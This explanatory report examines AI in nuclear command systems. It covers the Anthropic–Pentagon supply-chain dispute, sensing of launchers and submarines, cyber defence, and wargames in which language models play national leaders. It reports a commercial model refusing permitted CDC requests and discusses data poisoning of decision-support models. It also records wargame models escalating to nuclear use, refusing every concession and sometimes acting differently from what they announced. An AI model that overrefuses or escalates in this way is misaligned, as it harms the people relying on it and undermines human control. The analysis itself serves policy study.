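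Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to Anthropic having a veto over the department, telling the company that other suppliers would never hold one. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 27 February 2026, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk or might use emergency production powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later held it against the government that it had inconsistently treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

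Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which the government had never before done to an American firm. The Pentagon relied on two laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

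On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause important operations to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

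The California record weakens one version of this fear, because Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the monitoring software could record a risk score but not interrupt the model. However, a model can still refuse a request because of its training, which requires no outside access. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was not using Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem.

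The case shows how a problem with one supplier can affect several functions at once, whoever wins in court. Claude was the only advanced commercial model on the Pentagon's classified systems in March 2026, according to CBS News. Michael later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". By 10 September, more than six months after the ban, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Maven kept running throughout because Palantir's platform could work with other companies' models. Switching models would not help if the fault were in the platform.

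### Did Claude reach nuclear systems?

On 6 March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo giving commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News and Reuters obtained the memo, and the Pentagon confirmed it was genuine. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that Davies told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. CBS News also lists cyber warfare. Davies allowed exemptions for work directly supporting national security operations if no alternative existed.

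A second memo, dated 2 April, moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense (2026) found it almost identical to the first, except that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

The memo is good evidence that officials thought Anthropic's products might be in systems connected with nuclear weapons. It does not establish that they were, let alone that Claude played a part in warning or launch procedures. An official removing a product from an entire department would reasonably list the most sensitive systems first, whether or not anyone had found the product there. "Nuclear weapons" systems can also include those used for maintenance records and supply contracts.

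Claude could have reached these systems indirectly. According to the court record, defence contractors supply the government with products that contain Claude or that they built with Anthropic's technology. A programmer might have used Claude to write part of a maintenance program, and the code would remain after they stopped using the model. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that most suppliers would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain.

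### What US officials want AI to do in nuclear command

US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). The plans for NC3 go further. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) describes several of them, drawing on a discussion among Air Force and Space Force officers and earlier remarks by General Cotton, then head of Strategic Command.

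Cotton wanted AI to speed up the work around a decision, such as processing intelligence, tracking the state of US forces and preparing options. If a president asked how to carry out a particular course of action, Cotton wanted to reply in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. That difference matters because a president facing an incoming attack would have tens of minutes at best.

Major General Ty Neuman of US Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the country's bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, wanted AI to help deliver orders. Future networks will offer many routes from the President to a bomber or missile crew, and an enemy may have compromised some of them. Neuman expected AI to pick the fastest and safest route because a human operator could not.

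Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict when communications equipment will need maintenance and to spot trends in cyber security data. Similarly, the Air Force wants a single AI interface for its ageing Minuteman III missiles' maintenance data, which is spread across 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*.

The officers ruled out letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said that a human would always make that decision, and that this human would be the President. Cotton promised that Strategic Command would never have a machine like the computer in the 1983 film *WarGames*, which takes control of US nuclear missiles. These assurances still allow AI in almost everything before and after the decision, including the assessment a president receives of whether an attack is under way.

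Neuman's remarks also show how hard it may be to keep a person in meaningful control. Neuman wanted a human in the loop because corrupted data could make an AI system's output unreliable. But Neuman had also said that a human could not tell which communication routes were compromised, so the person would need AI to check the route and would be a weak safeguard against an AI system that picked the wrong one.

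It is unclear how much of this exists. In March 2025 Cotton told Congress there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" machine learning in the nuclear systems architecture. The phrase suggests adoption was at an early stage, although a public statement might leave out classified work.

### The link between nuclear and conventional command

AI could also enter nuclear command through networks shared with conventional forces. The Pentagon intends to connect NC3 to Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), its plan for linking all its forces. This could let a commander see conventional and nuclear developments together. In October 2024 Cotton said that superior AI would allow "a more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities" and so strengthen deterrence. He added that strong cyber security was critical to protect NC3 from attack or manipulation.

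Maven may already be part of this link. Edwards reports that the Joint Staff uses the system, as do the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. Mazol said that the Pentagon was spreading it to "all the commands". Strategic Command is one of them, so some of its staff probably have access to Maven or soon will. They could be using it only to plan conventional operations and manage ordinary supplies, which Strategic Command also does, so their access would not mean that Maven carries missile-warning data or launch orders.

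A connection between the networks could matter even if no AI system entered NC3. Intelligence officers might use Maven to judge whether an adversary is moving its forces, then pass on their conclusion by telephone. That judgement would shape how nuclear commanders interpret a warning, although an inspector who examined only the nuclear equipment would find no AI. The March memo covered Anthropic's software but could not remove conclusions that analysts had already reached using that software.

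### China, India and the United States compared

Saalman's February 2026 survey for SIPRI classifies equipment that uses AI by function, which makes it possible to compare three countries whose policy statements use different terms. None of the three governments has fully explained where AI fits into its nuclear forces, so Saalman examined technical papers, news coverage and industry reports as well as official documents on nuclear policy to find out which equipment uses AI and for what.

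| Function | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile guidance | DF-26 missiles and hypersonic glide vehicles | – | – |
| Sensing and awareness | Radars, early-warning platforms and bombers | Imagery on Rafale fighters | Sensor pods for B-52H bombers |
| Modelling and prediction | Jilin-1 and Taijing-4 satellites | Analysis of threat patterns; language models | Data analysis and testing for the F-35 fighter |
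| Production and upkeep | – | Manufacture of Agni and Prithvi missiles; warship management | Diagnostics for NC3 equipment; care of the warhead stockpile |
| Uncrewed vehicles | GJ-11 combat drone; underwater vehicles | Ghatak combat drone; underwater vehicles | XQ-58A Valkyrie combat drone |

The table gives examples from Saalman's summary, and a dash means only that the summary has none. Many entries are nuclear-related but not part of a nuclear weapon or its command system. Saalman writes that India's AI-related weapons are not strongly nuclear-related but could be adapted for nuclear use. Saalman also writes that AI "may have been" or is being integrated into the US examples, a description that covers both equipment in service and equipment under test.

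The US entries on the warhead stockpile are among the best supported. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, published a strategy for using AI to design components, run simulations, inspect manufactured parts and monitor ageing weapons. Saalman also reports that the National Laboratories use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's models therefore support nuclear research at the laboratories, military operations through Maven and office work through GenAI.mil. Anthropic's models have also spread across several functions.

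For China, the evidence about command is less direct. Secondary sources describe a growing network of long-range radars and warning satellites that would send information to joint command posts. Saalman reasonably infers that AI would help China's missile force sort this data and pass it on quickly, but does not report that Chinese commanders already use it this way. Chinese technical papers need similar caution. Many analyse American systems, so a paper about an AI technique may show what Chinese researchers are studying rather than what China has built.

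India's government discloses even less. A 2022 report from its defence production department covers AI for cyber security, logistics, surveillance and autonomous weapons, but does not contain the word "nuclear". Indian officials at the United Nations declined to discuss the subject with Saalman. Most Indian writing on AI in nuclear command comes from academics and retired officers.

Saalman warns that these differences in openness make it hard to judge where human control would apply in each country. The United States publishes by far the most about AI and nuclear forces, and China is a distant second. Counting published examples could therefore make the United States seem to rely most on AI, when it may only have disclosed more. Even the American record has become less complete, since Washington did not publish a nuclear posture review in 2025.

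Saalman considers technical, media and industry reports a more even basis for comparison, because they exist for all three countries. But these reports have their own bias, because manufacturers have a commercial reason to advertise AI in a product even when the "AI" is conventional software or a feature still in development. A report that a radar contains AI is more convincing if it explains what the AI does and states whether the radar is in service.

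### The other nuclear-armed states

SIPRI's survey does not cover the remaining six nuclear-armed states, so evidence about them is more scattered. Russia's best-known examples, the Poseidon underwater drone and the robots that guard its mobile missiles, are autonomous vehicles, and they don't show whether Russia uses one model or platform for both intelligence and nuclear command. Britain's interest in language models for cyber defence is not evidence that it has connected them to its nuclear submarines.

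The Indian part of the survey contains an indirect clue about France. India's Rafale fighters can carry an AI image-processing device made by the French company Thales. France builds the Rafale and also uses it to carry nuclear missiles, so the same device could in principle serve on French nuclear aircraft, though the Indian example does not establish that it does. Saalman describes Pakistan as one of the neighbours India has in mind when it uses AI to watch its borders, but this is not evidence of how Pakistan itself uses AI.

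## Why does the same capability both protect nuclear forces and threaten them?

A radar satellite that passes over a missile base can give its owner early warning of an attack. The same images could help the owner plan an attack on the base, and the country that runs the base cannot tell which use the owner intends. Cyber defence raises a similar problem, because anyone who finds a weakness in a network can either repair it or exploit it. AI makes it faster and cheaper to search images for missiles and networks for weaknesses. It can therefore help both to protect nuclear forces and to threaten them, sometimes with the same software.

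### More time for leaders

The time leaders have to respond to a missile warning is the missile's flight time minus the time staff need to detect it, check the data and send orders. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detection and checking take eight, and sending orders takes five, leaders have 17 minutes to decide. If AI cut detection and checking to three minutes, they would have 22. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists this extra time among the possible benefits of AI in early warning. Agahi adds that AI could improve how staff verify and present the information.

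Leaders could use the extra minutes to wait for data from another sensor or to telephone the other government, but they might not. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) warn in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that faster software may push officials to react faster, which would make miscalculation more likely.

Better sensors can also make the warning system harder to destroy. The United States relies on a small number of large warning satellites, most of them in very high orbits, and a rival that disabled a few could blind it. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes replacing them with a network of many small, cheap satellites in low orbits, which an attacker could not easily disable. Small satellites with infrared cameras have already detected rocket plumes. A network of hundreds would produce far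 more data than staff could sort by hand, so it would probably depend on AI.

In peacetime, surveillance can calm a rivalry. A state that can count its rival's missiles and see whether they are on alert has less reason to assume the worst. It can also check whether the rival is keeping to an arms control agreement.

### Finding launchers on land

Surveillance becomes a threat when it locates weapons that depend on staying hidden. A missile silo cannot move, so an attacker with accurate missiles needs only its coordinates. Several states therefore also put missiles on truck-mounted launchers. To destroy one, an attacker has to collect images of the right area, pick out the launcher (the step where AI helps most), and track it until a weapon arrives.

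Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which on average occur together over land only about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather data for two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States and found that cameras could have observed all four at once for less than 1% of the year.

Radar is the more serious threat because it works at night and through cloud, but its high cost used to limit its use. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. It could have imaged a given area in fine detail only 20% to 40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, at roughly $1 billion for each extra one.

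The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each one covers ground about 100 times more slowly than the satellites in the 2007 study, but Fetter and Sankaran calculate that hundreds or thousands of them could keep a persistent watch on the Earth's surface. The cost of surveillance therefore protects mobile launchers much less than it did.

Searchers still have to distinguish launchers from other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran note that software that mistook other vehicles for launchers only 0.01% of the time could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This would happen if there were about a million other vehicles for each launcher, which is plausible in a large country with busy roads.

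Software can also be wrong while reporting high confidence. In a US Air Force experiment reported in 2021, a program learned to recognise a missile from images taken at a slant. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but indicated a success rate of 90%. A planner who believed the higher figure might think a disarming strike was possible when it was not.

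A state can make its nuclear forces harder to find. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile inside a vehicle that looked exactly like an ordinary lorry. Even a very sharp satellite image would not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real ones. A state can also save its best disguises for wartime, so that a rival cannot train its software to recognise them beforehand. AI also helps the side that is hiding. Fetter and Sankaran expect that generative AI could produce convincing decoy radio signals, and that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

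Even after software has correctly identified a launcher, the launcher can drive away. If it travels at speed *v*, and a time *T* passes between the last sighting and the weapon's arrival, it could be anywhere in an area of up to π(*vT*)². At 40 kilometres an hour, a delay of 30 minutes gives an area of about 1,260 square kilometres, and a delay of ten minutes gives about 140. Cutting the delay to a third shrinks the area to a ninth, so faster image analysis helps an attacker a great deal. But AI cannot shorten a missile's flight, so an attacker firing from another continent would have to track the launcher throughout the flight and redirect the weapon on its way.

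Predictions that hiding would soon become impossible are not new. In October 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, said in a remark quoted by the Arms Control Association that it would become possible in the first quarter of the new century to track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". That period has now passed. Fetter and Sankaran judged in late 2024 that technologically mature and determined states could still offset such threats to their nuclear forces.

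Some nuclear forces are not hidden, because large radars cannot move and bombers spend much of their time on known airfields. AI-guided weapons have already damaged such forces. Su and colleagues report that Ukrainian drones struck Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025, with AI helping them navigate and recognise targets.

### Finding submarines

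Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. According to the U.S. Department of War, Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe testified that an adversary planning a first strike would have to account for submarines on patrol whose positions it did not know. If AI made those submarines easier to find, it would undermine the part of the US nuclear force that planners trust most to survive.

Satellites offer little help in finding submarines. A submarine moving fast near the surface makes waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which satellite radar might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.

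Magnetic sensors have attracted more attention because a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times more sensitive to detect a submarine ten times farther away. Conventional instruments have a range of a few hundred metres. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a superconducting sensor could reach a few kilometres, and that a quantum sensor at the theoretical limit could reach perhaps ten kilometres.

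US submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and stay within range of targets in Russia. Covering that area continuously with sensors that have a five-kilometre range would take millions of floating platforms. Scanning it once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater ones, operating nonstop. AI could steer the drones and help separate a faint signal from natural magnetic noise, but it could not detect a submarine that no sensor had come near.

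Submarines are easier to detect in narrow passages. A line of sensors across the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, could detect submarines as they went through, and AI could then help drones follow them. A state whose submarines must use such a passage to reach open water has more to fear from this than the United States does. Su and colleagues cite a December 2023 test by Australia, Britain and the United States of AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines. The test shows that the three navies want this capability, but not that they can follow a submarine for weeks. The submarine's crew could also release magnetic decoys to confuse the pursuit.

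### From fear of detection to larger arsenals

A state may react to the mere possibility that a rival can find its missiles. If it wants *R* warheads to survive an attack that it expects to destroy a share *k* of its force, it needs *R* / (1 − *k*) warheads. For 20 to survive, it needs 40 if it expects to lose half its force, 200 if it expects to lose 90%, and 400 if it expects to lose 95%. A small change in a planner's estimate of the rival's sensors can therefore double the arsenal that seems necessary. Missiles and submarines also stay in service for decades, so planners have to guess what sensors will be able to do long after they place the order.

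A rival sees only that a state's arsenal has grown, and may respond with more weapons of its own. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that make one state feel safer make another feel less safe.

Another possible response is to hide weapons better. *Supplemental Second-strike* (Christenson, May 2024), a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, recommends that the United States add intercontinental missiles on road vehicles. As Su and colleagues summarise it, the paper points to breakthroughs in anti-submarine warfare, helped by AI, quantum computing, better sensors and autonomous vehicles, that could endanger US missile submarines. The Heritage Foundation's *It Is Time to Make the Next Generation of America's ICBMs Road-Mobile* (January 2024) also presents road-mobile missiles as insurance in case submarines become detectable.

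A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, described growing concern in China and Russia that the technology for tracking mobile missile launchers would threaten their ability to retaliate once it matured. Each country's analysts thus tend to fear for the forces their own country relies on most. If both fears were justified, AI would also expose mobile missiles, the American remedy for vulnerable submarines.

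Other Chinese statements are more confident. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, said in 2020 that China could react within minutes and retaliate before an enemy's warheads landed. Yang did not mention AI in that remark, and a retired officer has reasons to sound confident in public. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance, was more cautious in 2025, warning that in an emergency leaders might doubt the output of opaque AI in nuclear control systems.

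Yang described what amounts to launch on warning, another possible response to a feared loss of second-strike capability. It depends on the warning being correct. US officials say China may be moving towards this posture and cite its new missile silos as evidence. Some analysts say the same of India, which now stores some missiles in sealed canisters that allow crews to keep warheads attached. India has also reportedly negotiated with Russia for a long-range warning radar.

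These examples fit the idea that fear of detection leads to riskier postures, but they do not show that AI caused the changes. Su and colleagues found that no one had yet directly linked AI to the Chinese and Indian efforts. Missile defences, more accurate conventional weapons and rivals' expansion give states similar reasons to act. Pakistan's motive for putting several warheads on one missile, for example, was partly India's improved missile defence, in which AI is only one component.

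A government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to use them early. In 2023 a UK House of Lords committee acknowledged that AI could threaten second-strike forces and so make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

### The BrahMos strike near Pakistan's command centres

India and Pakistan are neighbours, so a missile fired by one may reach the other within minutes. In May 2025 they exchanged strikes for four days after gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at several targets, including the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, which is near Pakistan's nuclear command centres.

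Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile might be carrying a nuclear warhead, according to NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React*. The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025) traced the remark to a video on X. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* calls the figure unverified, and Sanaullah had a political interest in making the Indian attack look reckless.

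The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* puts the missile's speed at about 2.8 times the speed of sound, or roughly 0.9 kilometres a second. At that speed, it would cover 27 to 40 kilometres in the time Sanaullah gave, but it would take more than five minutes to fly 300 kilometres. If his figure is accurate, Pakistan probably detected the missile late or identified its target only near the end of the flight. Better detection could have given Pakistani officers several more minutes.

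Better detection could not have told officers in Rawalpindi whether the BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead, because radar shows only a missile's speed and course. US Air Force intelligence listed BrahMos as a conventional weapon in 2017, but Indian media often describe it as nuclear-capable, and *Crisis by Confusion*, an essay from the Pakistani think tank CISS, argues that it could carry a compact nuclear warhead. The officers would have had to rely on other evidence, such as whether India had been moving nuclear warheads out of storage. Surveillance before the crisis could help provide that evidence, and in this case it would make both countries safer.

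AI's part in the episode is limited and open to dispute. Su and colleagues write that the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but they cite only the CISS essay for this. Even if the claim is right, guidance affects where a missile lands and has little effect on warning time, which was short because of the missiles' speed and the geography. AI may matter more in what follows, because Pakistan now has a strong reason to use it to speed up its own response, as Su and colleagues point out.

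### Repairing flaws and exploiting them

Cyber defenders have to find flaws in NC3 before an attacker does, and some of those flaws have been serious. Fetter and Sankaran recount that in the 1990s the US Defense Department discovered an electronic back door that outsiders could have used to send launch orders to missile submarines. The department has since found critical weaknesses in newer systems, including the Columbia-class submarine and the Sentinel missile, which are due to replace much of the current nuclear force.

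AI can read far more code than a human team and can watch a network for intruders around the clock. Cyber defence is one of the few uses of AI in nuclear command that already seem to be under way. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) say that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, but they identify NC3 cyber security as an area where work has continued.

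Skill at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders because both need to know where a flaw is and what triggers it. Defenders must then write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, and in a warning system they must do so without interrupting monitoring. Attackers need only one unfixed flaw, but they must also reach the machine. Nuclear networks are more isolated than most, and their owners can examine secret code that outsiders may never see. These conditions favour the defence, provided the owners search their code for flaws.

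Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 showed how a developer might try to favour defenders. The company restricted access to the model, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

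Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, but exploiting them is mostly an attacker's task, although defenders also do it to learn which flaws are dangerous. On Epoch AI's evidence, the clearest gain was in exploitation, the skill that attackers need more. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start of two months, which is little time to repair and retest equipment that a nuclear warning depends on. It ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

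Politics can also keep a defensive tool from the people who need it. The Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products a month before the company announced Mythos Preview.

Past cyberattacks suggest that a skilled attacker can do damage but cannot count on it. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled modems on a satellite network run by the company Viasat, hoping to disrupt Ukrainian command, but Ukraine's forces kept fighting effectively. More than 100 later attacks on satellite systems in that war were much cruder, which led Fetter and Sankaran to suggest that the most sophisticated attacks may work only once, against a victim who does not expect them.

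An attacker also can't rehearse on a rival's real nuclear network without risking discovery. For this reason, Fetter and Sankaran doubt that cyber weapons would tempt a state into a nuclear first strike it was not already considering. A state that had decided to strike might still use them to improve its chances. Israel reportedly used a cyberattack to blind Syrian air defences in 2007, before its aircraft bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building.

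### When spying looks like preparation for an attack

Spying on a nuclear network and sabotaging it begin with the same steps: getting in, learning how the network works and keeping a way back in. Levite and colleagues note that officials who find an intruder may therefore assume it plans sabotage. Fetter and Sankaran add that during a crisis officials may mistake even routine spying for the start of a first strike.

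AI could make this more common by improving cyber defence. A better detector finds more intrusions, including old ones missed for years. Suppose a state installs one during a crisis and soon finds a rival's software in its communications network. The software may predate the crisis, but an anxious government could easily connect the two. The government would also have to decide quickly whether its missiles would still receive their orders. If it doubted they would, it might disperse the missiles or hand launch authority to lower commanders, and the rival could read those steps as preparations for war.

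The traces may also point to the wrong intruder. Su and colleagues note that a third party could break into a network to provoke a conflict between two others. Because some satellites carry both nuclear and conventional messages, an intruder with a purely conventional target could end up inside a nuclear system.

A state could exploit this uncertainty. Fetter and Sankaran describe a hypothetical adversary that disables part of a missile defence system and then claims it will disable nuclear weapons next. The claim might be a bluff, but the victim could not easily test it in time. Good intrusion detection would help, because a government that had recently searched its own network would have some grounds for treating the claim as a bluff.

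### Corrupted training data

Adding AI to a defence also gives attackers something new to attack. Data poisoning means putting misleading examples into the data a model learns from, so that it later makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Su and colleagues warn that corrupted data could skew the output of decision-support software in nuclear command. Staff might not notice, because such systems are opaque. Su and colleagues present this as a risk and do not report that it has happened to a nuclear system.

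Poisoning is harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw, which programmers can usually fix by changing some lines of code. The effect of poisoning is spread across the model's parameters, so there is no faulty line to correct. A poisoned model may also pass every test that does not include the situation the attacker targeted. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on clean data, which requires knowing which data are clean.

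A model's vulnerability to data poisoning depends on where its training data come from. Anyone can add to the public text that language models learn from. A missile-warning model trained on a government's own sensor archive would be hard to poison directly, because an attacker would have to break into the archive. But an adversary can mislead the model without hacking anything, because it controls part of what the sensors record. If it always moved its launchers in a certain pattern before exercises, the model might learn that the pattern was harmless, and the adversary could use it again before a real attack.

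Chernavskikh and Palayer point to further weaknesses in military AI. An attacker might extract sensitive information from a model, such as the location of important sites, or disable the system when its users most need it. A state that relies on AI to protect its nuclear networks must therefore also protect the AI, its training data and the company that supplied it.

### What decides between optimists and pessimists

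Optimists expect the protective uses to outweigh the threats. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI could strengthen nuclear stability. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear deterrence?* (2025), Sharma argues that history makes it unlikely that AI will undermine deterrence. Earlier predictions that hiding would become impossible, such as Fogleman's, have failed, which supports Sharma's view. But those failures are weaker evidence when the technology is changing quickly.

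The pessimists include Christenson and the Tsinghua researchers, who fear for different forces. In the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike*, pimpale makes a more radical version of their case, arguing that AI-assisted research could make a disarming first strike practical. On this view, the new sensors and weapons AI might help invent matter more than how well today's software analyses satellite images.

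Physical limits support the optimists' argument most strongly at sea. AI-assisted research might make 100,000 underwater drones affordable, but it would not change how fast a magnetic field weakens with distance. The pessimists' argument depends on a different way of detecting submarines, one that works over hundreds of kilometres and that decoys cannot defeat. The limits are weaker on land, where cheap radar satellites have already removed one of them. A small country with few roads also has fewer places to hide a launcher than Russia or China.

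An attacker also has to destroy almost the whole force at once. If a state has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and on average two or three would survive. At 99% the chance rises to about 61%, which still leaves roughly a 40% chance that at least one launcher survives to retaliate. These figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others, which would not be true if AI found a signal that could expose every launcher, or if the defender found a disguise that fooled the software and might let most of the force escape.

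What either side gains from AI also depends on how well its organisations use it. An attacker's analysts, commanders and missile crews would have to act on the software's findings within minutes, in an operation they could never fully rehearse. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and confused the US Patriot defence system, which needed eleven software changes before it worked against them. There would be no time for such changes during a nuclear attack. The defender's habits matter as much. Mobile launchers that rarely leave their garages gain little protection from being mobile, and a flaw that AI finds in a warning network stays dangerous until someone fixes it.

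These limits make a successful disarming strike unlikely in the near future, at least against a large and well-prepared nuclear force. They do less to stop the build-up of arms, because governments plan for what a rival might be able to do in 20 years. Reassuring a rival is also difficult. To convince a rival that it cannot find the rival's submarines, a navy would have to reveal how its sensors work, which could help the rival hide them better.

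## What do experiments show about AI that advises commanders?

Commanders usually work from an assessment and a short list of possible actions, which their staff prepare from raw sensor data. Armed forces want decision-support software to take over part of that work. Some researchers test such software by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries and recording how often the models escalate. Others give people advice from an AI system and see whether they accept it when it is wrong. Predicting what would happen in a real command post requires both kinds of evidence, but the two mostly come from separate experiments.

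### Between the warning and the order

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) dates military decision support to the 1970s. Early systems used decision trees, which work through a branching series of questions, while newer ones learn patterns from data. In a nuclear crisis, such a system could summarise reports, rank threats by urgency, propose options and predict the adversary's response to each.

In each job, AI can influence a decision that a human still makes. Suppose a warning satellite reports four missiles and the president must choose a response. A summary that omits a recent fault in the satellite would make an attack look more certain. A list of options that leaves out waiting for radar data would make the president less likely to wait. A forecast that the adversary will back down after a limited strike would make that strike look safer.

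A president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of nuclear attack, and fewer if a submarine had fired from nearby. In that time, software would mostly summarise the warning and retrieve options that planners had already prepared. It could have more influence in the preceding days, while staff were judging the adversary's intentions, setting alert levels and writing those options. Most experiments with language models simulate this earlier period, so they are better evidence about crisis planning than about the last few minutes.

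### Language models as national leaders

Many later studies build on an experiment by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat, all of which are now old. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country picked from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and a language model described the consequences. The simulations opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and the researchers repeated each one ten times.

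All five models escalated at first, even from the neutral opening, and all tended to start arms races. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Nuclear strikes were rare, but they came suddenly and in no pattern the researchers could predict. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the finished products an armed force would buy.

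Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and made the crisis nuclear from the start. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Actions at the nuclear level carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that escalated them by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

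| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached limited nuclear use or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 2, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 1, chosen deliberately |

The win counts exclude games between copies of the same model, and the totals of 14 count those games twice. At least one side reached limited nuclear use or higher in 95% of the games. That category includes two options that are only threats, so the figure may overstate how often a side used a nuclear weapon. Payne records three strategic threats made before either side had used one.

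No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did in about 7% of their choices. Nuclear threats usually failed. The rival stepped down after only 25% of 268 actions at the nuclear level.

Payne's games also tested forecasting, one of the four jobs of decision support. Forecasts were close to the rival's actual move between 51% and 66% of the time, depending on the model. Between 6% and 11% of forecasts badly underestimated how far the rival would go. Some of these misses came when a correct forecast mattered most. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack from GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2, which had been restrained until then, launched several nuclear strikes.

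### How much the rules of the game matter

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A concession therefore lost territory unless the rival conceded at least as much. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so the lack of concessions may show that they had learned how to win this game. It is weaker evidence that they would advise a government never to compromise.

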